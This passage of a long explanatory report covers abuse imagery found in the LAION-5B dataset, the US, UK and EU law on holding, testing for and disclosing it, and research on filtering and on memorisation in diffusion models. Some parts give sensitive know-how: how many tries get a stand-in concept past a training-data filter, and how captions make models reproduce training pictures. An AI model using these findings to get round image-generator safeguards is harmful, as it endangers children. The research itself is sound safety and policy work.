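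LAION had some awareness of the danger. 404 Media found that its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had written on Discord, a chat platform, that the team had tried to eliminate illegal links "but there's no guarantee all of them are out". But a publisher cannot work out which links to remove from a general doubt like this, and the doubt does not justify withholding the details once somebody has them.

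Stanford also needed time to have its matches confirmed, and could hardly have issued a warning based on a few suspicious captions. But by early December it knew enough to give two or three days' confidential notice and ask for the whole dataset to be withdrawn, with no corrected version published. This would have done the public almost no harm.

It matters more to the victims how soon the websites hosting the pictures are notified. Stanford had passed the addresses to C3P during the audit. LAION was troubled that about a thousand links were still live more than a year after it assembled the dataset, and called on the police to act faster against the hosts.

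### What US law requires and forbids

US federal law makes it a crime to possess CSAM knowingly, with no general exception for research. A researcher who downloaded LAION-5B's pictures in 2022 had no reason to think that any were illegal, but one who kept them after reading about the audit would find it much harder to plead ignorance. The law offers a defence to people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a full download of LAION-5B might contain hundreds.

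The duty to report, in section 2258A of Title 18, applies to companies that provide online communication or storage services. That includes Amazon but probably not a university laboratory that merely holds a dataset. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* sets out the main terms. A provider that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For repeat offences the limits are $1 million and $850,000. Providers must keep the reported material secure for a year, but they do not have to monitor or search for anything.

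These rules give developers a reason not to scan their training data. A developer that finds abuse images has to report them, store them securely and answer questions about them, but one that never looks has none of these duties, even if its data contains such images.

Congress has avoided ordering companies to scan their users' files partly because a court might treat a compulsory scan as a government search, which the Fourth Amendment restricts. That concern is much weaker for pictures a company has copied from public web pages, so Congress could probably require developers to check crawled data against hash lists without the same difficulty.

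Gupta concluded in January 2024 that a model's weights, unlike pictures, are probably not a "visual depiction" under US law, even if the model was trained on CSAM. A company may therefore have to destroy a dataset but be free to distribute a model trained on it, which is why withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 was Runway's decision.

The training data may still affect the legal status of what a model generates. In a 2024 paper, Pfefferkorn argued that the government may criminalise a computer-generated abuse image if it depicts a real, identifiable child or if the training set included actual abuse imagery. Otherwise, the image is likely to be protected speech under Supreme Court precedent. On this reading, a prosecutor would not have to show that the abuse images in the training set influenced the picture in question. A defendant could reply that a few hundred files among billions made no difference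 to the output.

### Can researchers test a model lawfully?

An auditor who wants to know whether a model has memorized abuse images would normally prompt it and inspect the results. Kale and colleagues point out that this would generate CSAM, which violates US law. Developers face the same legal risk when they test their own safeguards.

Pfefferkorn has proposed that Congress create a safe harbor, meaning protection from prosecution, for companies that deliberately try to make their models fail in this way. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* presents the proposal as a way to make widely used models safer. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks the states for similar protection for good-faith work to prevent CSAM, and also calls for reports that NCMEC and the police can act on more easily. OpenAI would itself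 benefit from such protection, but the problem is still real. It is hard to write an exception that an offender cannot claim by calling a collection of abuse images research.

The US bill that deals most directly with datasets is the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced on 22 July 2025. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology one year to write a voluntary framework for developers to find, remove and report CSAM in datasets scraped from the web. The Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025) described the aim as encouraging developers to deal with "known" material, though the bill's text also covers material that is not on any list.

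A developer that followed the framework would be protected from lawsuits over its search, unless it acted with gross negligence, recklessness or malice, or committed intentional misconduct. The bill does not mention protection from prosecution, and it leaves section 2258A unchanged. The lawsuit protection covers developers and people who specialise in collecting training data. LAION might qualify, but an outside auditor such as Thiel probably would not.

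The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiList. Two related bills had got further by then, though neither is mainly about vetting training data. The STOP CSAM Act was awaiting a Senate vote, and the ENFORCE Act had moved to the House. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

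### Britain's authorised testers

The British government has accepted the argument for lawful testing. In its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate imagery, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. They therefore could not check whether their safeguards worked.

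The resulting law lets a minister authorise particular organisations to run such tests. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates, and promises a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it, change it or withdraw it, and can make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament has to approve the general rules but not each tester. Some campaigners thought the plan did not go far enough, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

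The power to make these rules came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the rules and authorise a tester. It covers tests of what a technology can create. An authorised tester might be able to examine a model's training data as part of such a test, but the power does not clearly cover a researcher who wants to search a dataset for old photographs, as Thiel did.

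The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in late July 2026. It covers things made or adapted for creating abuse images, so a general model does not become illegal merely because its training data contained some. The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and "will not criminalise AI developers". A website operator that unknowingly hosts such a generator for a user commits no offence if it removes the file promptly after finding out.

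Other criminal laws may still apply to those who offer general models. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) concludes that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk when users generate abuse images. Their liability may depend on the type of image, the provider's moderation and the model's intended purpose.

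### What developers have to disclose

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template for these summaries, published in July 2025, has a section where the company describes in general terms how it avoided or removed illegal content, for example with blocklists, keywords or classifiers.

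A company can complete this section of the template without stating how many files it found, which hash lists it used, or whether it searched before or after training. It also doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. A description of LAION's 2021 filter would have looked acceptable here, even though the filter missed some illegal content. The duty falls on companies that offer models, so an organisation that publishes only a dataset does not have to complete the template.

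Industry pledges are more specific about CSAM but have no legal force. In April 2024, Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human announced that ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, had committed to a set of child-safety principles. The companies promised to source training data responsibly, detect and remove any CSAM in it, report confirmed cases and publish their progress. Thorn has long experience with CSAM and a commercial interest in searching for it.

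Amazon's unexplained 2025 reports show that outsiders can learn little from a promise to detect and report illegal content. A more useful progress report would give the number of files scanned, the hash lists and thresholds used, the number of matches that reviewers confirmed, and the models already trained on the data.

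## Does abuse material in the training data explain a model's ability to produce it?

People were using open image generators to produce CSAM before anyone had confirmed that the training data contained any. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report with Thorn, described the problem in June 2023. At the time, the researchers assumed that models were combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children, according to The Blaze's account of Thiel's later audit. The audit raised the possibility that models had also learned directly from abuse images.

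If direct learning is the main cause, removing abuse images from the training data should remove most of the model's ability to produce them. If composition is the main cause, the model could still produce new abuse images even if the developer removed every one from the training data.

### The case for each explanation

Direct learning is plausible because a model may need only a few hundred pictures to learn something specific. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training pictures Stable Diffusion needs to imitate a person's face or an art style. They counted the training pictures of 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and 800 art styles, then had the models generate 1,000 pictures of each. The likeness improved sharply between 200 and 600 training pictures, depending on the model and the subject. LAION's hash search matched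 at least 788 links in the English part of LAION-5B, which is above that range.

However, the comparison makes direct learning look easier than it probably was. A celebrity's pictures show the same face and have captions that share a name, while the abuse images show different people and nothing suggests that their captions have a word in common. Some of the 788 links may also lead to duplicates. The threshold is also an estimate, because Verma and colleagues compared famous people with obscure ones in finished models and assumed that the number of pictures explained the difference. They estimate that testing this by retraining would cost about $10 million for a single subject with 100,000 pictures.

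The case for composition starts with how much sexual material and how many pictures of children are in the training data. About 176 million entries in LAION-5B have a high score for sexual content. If 7% of its pictures show children, as in CC3M, there are also 410 million pictures of children. For each of Stanford's 3,226 suspected entries, there would then be about 55,000 sexual entries and 127,000 pictures of children. Thiel also gave composition a large role. He told Hendrix that the first Stable Diffusion models had trained on abuse images, adult sexual images and pictures of children together, and that such models are "just really good at combining concepts".

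The two explanations can both be partly right. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would have to remove some of the training pictures and train the model again:

| Pictures removed | Result if direct learning dominates | Result if composition dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Only abuse images | Ability falls sharply | Ability hardly changes |
| All pictures of children, including abuse images | Ability falls sharply | Ability falls sharply |
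| All sexual pictures, including abuse images | Ability falls sharply | Ability falls sharply |

Only the first of these experiments can distinguish between the explanations, and nobody appears to have published it. Researchers would have to train one of the two models on abuse images, which they could not lawfully hold, then generate abuse imagery with both models and have people judge it. Creţu and colleagues say that this is unethical, and illegal in the countries where they work. It would also mean using victims' pictures again without their consent. A researcher could lawfully train a model on cleaned data, but testing whether it can generate abuse imagery would still be illegal unless a government authorised the test, as Britain plans to do.

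Stable Diffusion's developers trained the 2.x versions without pictures that had high unsafe scores, and O'Brien and Hadero reported that newer versions made harmful content much harder to create. But nearly all the abuse images that LAION later matched also had high scores, so the filter would have removed most of them together with the pornography. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether removing the abuse images or removing the pornography made the difference.

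### What the Stanford audit showed about ability

The audit showed that models had very probably trained on abuse images, but it did not measure what they learned from them. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says that the amount of CSAM does not necessarily mean that it "drastically influences" the output beyond the model's ability to combine concepts, but that it "likely does still exert influence". This inference is reasonable given how training works, but the audit did not test it by comparing models.

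O'Brien and Hadero write at the start of their news story that the images "have made it easier" for AI systems to produce explicit imagery of fake children. This is a stronger claim than the Stanford group makes later in the story, which is only that the images are likely influencing this ability.

In a case study published by Partnership on AI, Thorn considers Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk, partly because its training data included CSAM and partly because the model trained on explicit pictures of adults alongside harmless pictures of minors. Thorn does not estimate how much each contributed to the risk.

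Generated images of real victims are also weak evidence about a model's original training data. IWF (2026) reports that its analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. The original model may have learned the victim's appearance from its training data, but offenders also adapt released models to particular victims, which could produce the same likeness.

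### Can a model combine things it has never seen together?

Researchers can lawfully test a model's ability to combine concepts by leaving harmless combinations out of its training data. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, did this with celebrity portraits labelled by gender, hair colour and whether the person was smiling. These attributes make eight combinations, and the models trained on only four. A diffusion model could still produce a convincing unsmiling man with blond hair, a combination missing from its training data. Another model, which builds pictures from a fixed set of tokens, produced a badly distorted face. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, so it should combine concepts more like the first model than the second.

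Incomplete labels made composition much less reliable. When Farid and colleagues trained a model on simple shapes and hid each attribute from it 10% of the time, it failed to produce some of the unseen combinations. Web captions leave out far more than that. Web-scale datasets are also much more varied, which should help a model infer the missing attributes from the images, but these small experiments don't show how far variety makes up for poor captions.

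*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), an earlier study of diffusion models on synthetic pictures, found that the ability to combine concepts depends on the product of the abilities to produce each one. As a simple illustration, a model that gets each of two concepts right 90% of the time would get both right about 81% of the time, but only 25% of the time if it gets each right half the time. By this reasoning, removing a few thousand abuse images would leave a model's ability to combine children and sexual content almost intact, because it could still learn each concept from millions of other pictures.

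More recently, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found limits to composition in diffusion models trained on drawings of simple objects. In one test, the models saw 11 of the 32 possible pairings of four shapes and eight colours. On the other pairings, they got the shape right 93% of the time and the colour 95% of the time. With three quarters of the pairings in the training data, they made no mistakes. Training on more pairings helped when the total number of pictures stayed the same, but adding pictures of the same pairings did not consistently help.

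The models did worse on other pairings. When they drew an unseen combination of shape and number of objects, they got the shape right only 10% of the time, even after training on three quarters of the combinations. They also did poorly outside the range of their training data. A model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw slightly larger ones, but failed from 27 pixels upwards.

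Composition may therefore be enough for a model to produce abuse imagery if such imagery is only a new pairing of familiar things. If it has features that appear in neither adult pornography nor ordinary photographs of children, real abuse images could teach a model something it could not easily learn from those sources. We cannot tell which is true from experiments with coloured shapes.

### Does it matter how often a combination appears?

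Two studies of CLIP, the type of model that early versions of Stable Diffusion use to read captions, measured how the frequency of concepts in training data affects ability. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, picked test photographs with objects that CLIP had seen separately but never together. When given a caption, CLIP found the right photograph about as often as it did for familiar combinations. The researchers could predict its success from the geometric mean of how often each object *o* had appeared in training:

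f_avg = (f(*o*₁) · f(*o*₂) · … · f(*o*ₙ))^(1/n)

One rare object lowers this average a lot. If one object appears in a million pictures and another in a hundred, their geometric mean is 10,000. This suggests that the concept a model has learned least well limits what it can combine, whether or not it has seen the concepts together.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the combination matters too. They counted how often pairs of words occurred together in LAION-400M's captions and compared this with what chance would produce:

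PMI(*a*, *b*) = log[ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative when they occur together less often. CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in a picture was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of word pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest.

These results are compatible, since a model can handle unfamiliar combinations and still do better with familiar ones. The combination in abuse imagery, children and sexual content, is very rare in LAION-5B. If 7% of the dataset's pictures show children and 3% are sexual, about 12 million would be expected to be both by chance, but Stanford identified only 3,226 suspected cases. Even if the true number were several times higher, the combination would be hundreds of times rarer than chance predicts. A few thousand real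 examples might therefore help a model more than their share of the data suggests, although neither study tested this.

Both studies measured how well CLIP recognises pictures, which may differ from how well a generator produces them. But Qu and Xie also used Flux, a more recent image generator, to make test pictures of 200,000 concept pairs, some of which never occurred together in LAION-400M's captions. They found the pictures realistic even for rare pairs. Flux may have trained on pictures of pairs that are missing from LAION-400M, so this is only suggestive evidence that it can combine concepts it learned separately.

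Together, these studies suggest that a model like Stable Diffusion could probably produce some abuse imagery without having trained on any. The abuse images in LAION-5B may still have affected what models trained on it can produce.

### Training without pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues tested the second kind of removal in the table above, using "child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. They trained one model on all the pictures they had from CC3M and another on a filtered version, then did the same with LAION-Face. They started both models in each pair from the same weights and kept the data in the same order, so any difference would come from the filter.

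The filter was the best one the team had the resources to run, but it still left about 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M (about 0.6% of the remaining pictures) and 519,000 in LAION-Face (about 2.1%). The researchers trained the image-generating network from scratch but used a text encoder already trained on other data, so the filtered models could still receive useful information about the word "child" from the encoder.

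Online raters used a scale from −3 to 3 to score their confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses. They judged 100 pictures from each unfiltered model and 900 from each filtered one. After the researchers allowed for differences in style and quality, confidence was 2.4 points lower for the filtered CC3M model than for the unfiltered one, and 2.1 points lower for the filtered LAION-Face model than for its unfiltered version.

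The team counted a picture as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident. If a model succeeds with probability *r* on each try, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that a user needed 12 tries with the filtered CC3M model, and nine with the filtered LAION-Face model, for a 95% chance of at least one success. Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24% per picture. Filtering added up to about ten tries, so the unfiltered CC3M model must have needed about two. If it needed exactly two, it succeeded at least 78% of the time. The filter therefore greatly reduced the success rate per try but did little to stop a persistent user, who can generate another picture in seconds.

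Filtering also made the children look older. Raters' average age estimate rose from 7.6 to 15.0 years for CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 for LAION-Face. One likely reason is that detectors often mistake teenagers for adults, so more pictures of teenagers may have survived the filter. The shift might make a model less useful to some offenders, but sexual imagery of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Adapting an open model can undo nearly all of this protection, even if the original filter was perfect.

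The experiment does not show whether the remaining ability came from composition, because the filter missed thousands of pictures of children, some of whom may have been wearing glasses. Removing only the pictures of children wearing glasses, while keeping all other pictures of children and of glasses, would be closer to removing only abuse images. The team did not train such a model, although doing so would be lawful.

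Removing a concept completely from the training data can stop a model from producing it in ordinary use. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier team that removed pictures of people from its training data and could not get the model to produce any. They also tried to make an older Stable Diffusion model draw a Pokémon that appeared only after its training. They tried twenty detailed descriptions five times each, and none produced an image of it. A model's ability to combine concepts is evidently limited when one of them is missing from its training data.

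### What else the filter changed

The filter also affected harmless requests. The team generated 50 pictures each for "playground", "mother" and "woman" with every model. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because every picture in that dataset contains a face and many of the faces at playgrounds are children's. The filtered model trained on CC3M, which has many pictures without people, did not have this problem.

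Both filtered models produced older-looking mothers. With LAION-Face, images of women and mothers also looked less like photographs and more like paintings or other artwork. It was easier to get a recognisable adult woman when asking for a mother, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures of mothers included a child.

A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others. The LAION-Face model no longer made mothers look older, but the CC3M model became worse at generating playgrounds. A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most of the tests, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss such effects. The team expects that larger datasets would make the missing concepts easier to generate but might not correct the changes in how people look.

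### Are glasses a good stand-in for abuse?

Like CSAM, the stand-in combines a child with a second concept, and glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child. Using the stand-in also let ordinary people judge the results without seeing anything harmful.

But glasses change only a small part of a picture, and children often wear them in ordinary photographs. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex, and that their test covers only pictures with faces and omits other features that may matter to offenders. A model could be good at one combination and poor at the other, so the figure of 12 tries is not an estimate of how hard it is to generate abuse imagery with a filtered model.

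Other results are more likely to carry over because they concern children, the element common to both combinations. The filtered models could still generate images of children, and an imperfect filter would leave many more such images in a dataset of billions than in the datasets tested. This is good evidence that such a filter does not remove a model's ability to depict children. The researchers expect larger models to perform the task even more easily, but they tested only two datasets, both far smaller than LAION-5B.

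Testing a filter with pictures of children wearing glasses, as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery, gives stronger grounds for doubting the filter than for trusting it. If 12 tries are enough to get past the filter in such a test, its developer has little reason to call it a reliable barrier. Even if the filter had stopped all the pictures of children wearing glasses, the developer would still have to show that it also stopped abuse imagery.

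### What this means for developers

Developers should remove abuse images even if removal hardly changes what their models can do. Possessing these images is illegal in most countries. Thorn argues in its case study for Partnership on AI that consent is impossible for this material, so no developer could obtain permission to train on it. There is so little of it that removing it barely shrinks the training data.

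However, removing all known abuse images does not show that a model is safe. To limit composition, Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, which developers can do by removing either group. Removing the sexual pictures takes out about 3% of LAION-5B, while the filter for children discarded 27% of CC3M. Creţu and colleagues still chose to filter children because "child" is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. They also cite research showing that Stable Diffusion 2.x could still generate explicit pictures after its developers filtered the training data.

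Companies that offer a model only through their own service can combine filtering with other safeguards, but the team did not test such combinations. Creţu told Koltermann that companies should test their safeguards against realistic adversaries and publish the results, because many publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which ones they follow or how well those measures work.

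## When does an image model reproduce a picture it was trained on?

Perfect training would turn a diffusion model into a machine that outputs nothing but its training pictures. Given a picture *y* with added noise of strength σ, the network has to estimate the clean one. Several training pictures could have produced the same *y*, so the estimate with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of them. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, write this ideal denoiser for *N* training pictures *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on as

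D(*y*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(−‖*y* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖*y* − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose the dataset has only two pictures, at distances 0.5 and 3 from *y*. At σ = 1, the weight of the nearer one is

exp(−0.5²/2) / (exp(−0.5²/2) + exp(−3²/2)) = 0.8825 / (0.8825 + 0.0111) ≈ 99%.

At σ = 5, the distances matter much less, and the nearer picture gets only about 54% of the weight. Generation runs from high noise to low. Kaiser and Kollmann explain in *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) that the ideal estimate starts as an average of the whole dataset and ends as the nearest training picture, so every run ends in a copy.

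Repeats and captions change the weights. If the dataset held 100 copies of the farther picture, together they would have about 56% of the weight at σ = 1 instead of 1%. A caption restricts the average to the pictures that match it. If only one picture matches, the ideal denoiser returns it at every noise level.

### Why most generated pictures are new

Real networks stay well short of this ideal, partly because developers stop training too early to reach it. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sets of 128 to 32,768 grey face photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. The outputs looked good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copies began to appear only after roughly 300 steps per photograph, or 3 million steps for a set of 10,000. By this rule, a model trained on fewer than about 330 photographs would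 start copying before its outputs looked good.

Larger training sets delayed copying even when the researchers used every photograph at every step, so the delay does not occur only because each photograph comes up less often. They think the network first learns a smooth approximation that fits faces in general, and takes much longer to learn the sharp details of individual photographs. Larger networks began copying sooner. A network of a given size cannot store every photograph in a large enough set, however long it trains.

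The 300-step figure applies to tiny pictures and small networks, so it cannot show when Stable Diffusion starts copying. But it does help explain why a model trained on hundreds of millions of different pictures mostly produces new ones.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They removed duplicates from a face dataset, drew two sets with no photograph in common, trained a model on each, and started both models from the same random noise. With up to 100 photographs per set, each model copied photographs from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training photographs but were distorted. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled photographs in either set.

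When both models produced the same face, no single photograph can have been essential to it, because one of the models had been trained without that photograph. This is strong evidence that diffusion models can learn what faces have in common. But the researchers had made copying unlikely by training on similar pictures, with no duplicates and no captions. Web-scale datasets contain many duplicates, unusual pictures and captions that fit only one picture.

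### Copies recovered from early models

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, counted an output as replication if it contained an object or background that looked identical to one in a training picture, apart from minor changes. Models they trained on 300 face photographs often copied them, and models trained on 3,000 did so occasionally. They found no significant copying in a model trained on ImageNet.

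Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied from some of its training pictures. Researchers used randomly chosen LAION captions to generate 9,000 pictures, then compared them with 12 million training pictures. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, passed a similarity threshold above which they saw a significant amount of copying. Some of these reproduced only a background or a piece of furniture. None matched the training picture whose caption was used to generate it.

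The 1.88% figure is not a reliable rate for ordinary use. The team searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so it must have missed copies of other pictures. But the figure could also be too high, because LAION captions contain stock phrases that lead the model to reproduce particular training pictures, and ordinary users may use such phrases less often.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a much stricter definition. The team, which included Nicholas Carlini, counted only near-identical copies of whole pictures. A recognisable new portrait of Barack Obama did not count. The researchers chose the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 175 million images in an attempt to recover them, and used software to pick out likely copies. They also tested Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public,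 and looked for copies of unusual pictures:

| Model | Training pictures tried | Copies recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94, or 109 after a check by eye |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

Even among the most duplicated pictures, the team recovered only about one in 3,200 from Stable Diffusion. Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-identical copies in the training data, though the team had favoured such pictures in its search. In 58% of the recovered pictures, the main subject was a recognisable person.

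Imagen's much higher rate of 23 in 1,000 is not a fair comparison, because the top 1,000 pictures are more heavily duplicated than the top 350,000. The results for unusual pictures are more informative. Imagen reproduced three that appeared only once in its training data, so a picture can be at risk without being duplicated. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

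The researchers also trained 16 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny photographs. They found copies of 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5% of the collection, among about a million outputs.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying but does not prevent partial copies. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found "template" copies, which keep most of a training picture and vary the rest, even in outputs from systems whose developers had removed duplicates. A search for whole copies can easily miss them.

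### Repeated, unusual and typical pictures

Duplicated pictures in a web dataset are often also famous and have distinctive captions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of repetition. To isolate it, López Amado and colleagues repeated 64 CIFAR-10 pictures between 2 and 800 times in a training set and compared the resulting model with one trained on the same pictures without repeats. Of 50,000 outputs from the model trained with repeats, 16,605 were copies of the repeated pictures. That is a third of the output, although the repeated pictures made up only a fifth to a quarter of the training set. In a similar test, *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that a model can memorize duplicates while still producing new pictures from the rest of its data.

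López Amado and colleagues also measured how firmly a model holds on to a picture. They fed the picture to the denoiser, fed the result back in many times, and recorded the highest noise level at which the picture survived. For an ideal denoiser and a picture that makes up a small share θ of the data, at distance *d* from its only neighbour, this level is approximately

σ_c ≈ *d* / √(2 · log(1/θ))

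Doubling the distance doubles the level. Raising the picture's share a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, raises the level by only about 22%. The trained model behaved similarly. Its median level was 0.14 for pictures that appeared once and at least 1.04 for those that appeared eight times or more. Going from eight copies to 800 raised the median by only 38%.

A picture far from all others can therefore leave a lasting trace even without duplicates. To test this, the team added pictures to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, varying how much the additions differed from the rest. Near copies turned up among 100,000 outputs only for pictures that were in the training set about eight times or more, regardless of how unusual they were. But the survival test detected some coloured digits that had been there only once. It flagged 88% of the added digits that never appeared in the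 output, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also flagged about a quarter of the added photographs that resembled the rest of the set and never appeared in the output.

A model can store a picture that it almost never generates. An auditor who generates 100,000 pictures and finds no copies has shown that copying is rare in ordinary use, but not that the model has stored none of its training pictures.

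Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, explain how one model can both copy and invent. Let *p* be the probability that a random picture from the same source falls close to a given one. In a training set of *n* pictures, the expected number of close neighbours is

*n* · *p*

An idealised model reproduces a training picture when the expected number of other training pictures close enough to blend with it is far below one. If that number is far above one, the model can produce something in between. In experiments on CIFAR-10, as the dataset grew, copying disappeared first for pictures with many similar ones in the dataset and lasted longest for those with few. Total dataset size is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will copy an unusual picture.

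Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained models on 20,000 artificial strings, built by fixed rules from smaller parts, as a scene consists of objects and objects consist of parts. The models first reproduced strings made of common parts, even when the training set had no duplicates. The models overused these parts before they copied whole strings. The researchers report the same pattern in models trained on images.

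The two results may be compatible, because a picture can be unusual as a whole and still consist of common parts. Merger and Goldt measured how far a picture is from its neighbours, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues looked at how common its parts are and when copying begins. Neither study shows which effect is stronger in a generator trained on billions of captioned pictures, but both imply that removing duplicates is not enough to prevent copying.

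### How a caption can bring back its picture

Text-to-image models usually make two estimates of the finished picture at each step, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerate the difference. This is called guidance. If *c* is the estimate with the caption, *u* the one without it and *g* the strength of the guidance, the model uses

*u* + *g* · (*c* − *u*)

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) analyzes what happens when a model has learned one caption and picture too well. The first step starts from pure noise, so the model's estimate without the caption is close to the average of all training pictures. Its estimate with the caption may already be close to the training picture. If a pixel has an average brightness of 100 and a brightness of 120 in the training picture, guidance with *g* = 3 triples the difference and pushes the pixel to 160.

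Both estimates in the next step start from this result, so the caption affects even the estimate that does not use it. If both end up close enough to the training picture, the output is a copy. The derivation assumes both estimates are the best possible, so it shows how copying can happen but not how often.

The way Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short captions unintentionally made the caption's effect stronger. Its text encoder turns every caption into 77 embeddings and fills up short captions by repeating the marker that ends the text. This marker's embedding summarises the whole caption, so a short caption supplies the same summary dozens of times. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) found that blanking out the embeddings of the actual words often left a memorized picture largely intact. Replacing the repeated marker with a neutral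 symbol and hiding the original one greatly reduced copying without harming quality.

Exact copying is also much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which pads captions differently. Kim and No take this as support for their explanation, while *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) links the decline in newer models to training data without duplicates. Version 2.1 changed both the padding and the data, so comparing the versions cannot show how much each change contributed. Kim and No's experiments on version 1.4 are better evidence because they changed only how the model used the caption, not its weights.

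Much of this research depends on a few hundred captions that Webster published for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Kim and No found that some captions worked only with certain random starting points and that others produced a different picture from the one expected. They also wrote that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) found so few verified examples for SDXL, another later model, that it created its own by training the model further on 51 captioned pictures. Copying rates from 2022 and 2023 are not a reliable guide to current commercial generators.

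### Traces that fall short of a copy

A model can treat its training pictures differently from other pictures without ever reproducing them. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorization. They added noise to training pictures and to pictures the model had never used, then compared the average errors in restoring them:

gap = (error on unseen pictures − error on training pictures) / error on training pictures

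A gap of 0.1 means the error on unseen pictures is 10% higher. The gap grew with longer training and larger models, shrank with larger datasets, and was greatest at intermediate noise levels. During generation, the intermediate estimates also moved closer to the training pictures than to comparable unseen ones. These measurements show a bias towards the training data as a whole, but not which pictures influenced a given output. Identifying those pictures is the task of training data attribution.

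A model can also copy only part of a training picture. López Amado and colleagues applied their survival test to separate areas of pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to copy. In one example, the model reproduced a room from the training picture every time but varied the pattern on the curtain, and the test picked out the room. When averaged over each picture, the test's score separated both whole and partial copies from ordinary training pictures almost perfectly, although the test set was small, with 70 whole copies, 24 partial ones and 94 other pictures.

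### Detecting a copy before it is finished

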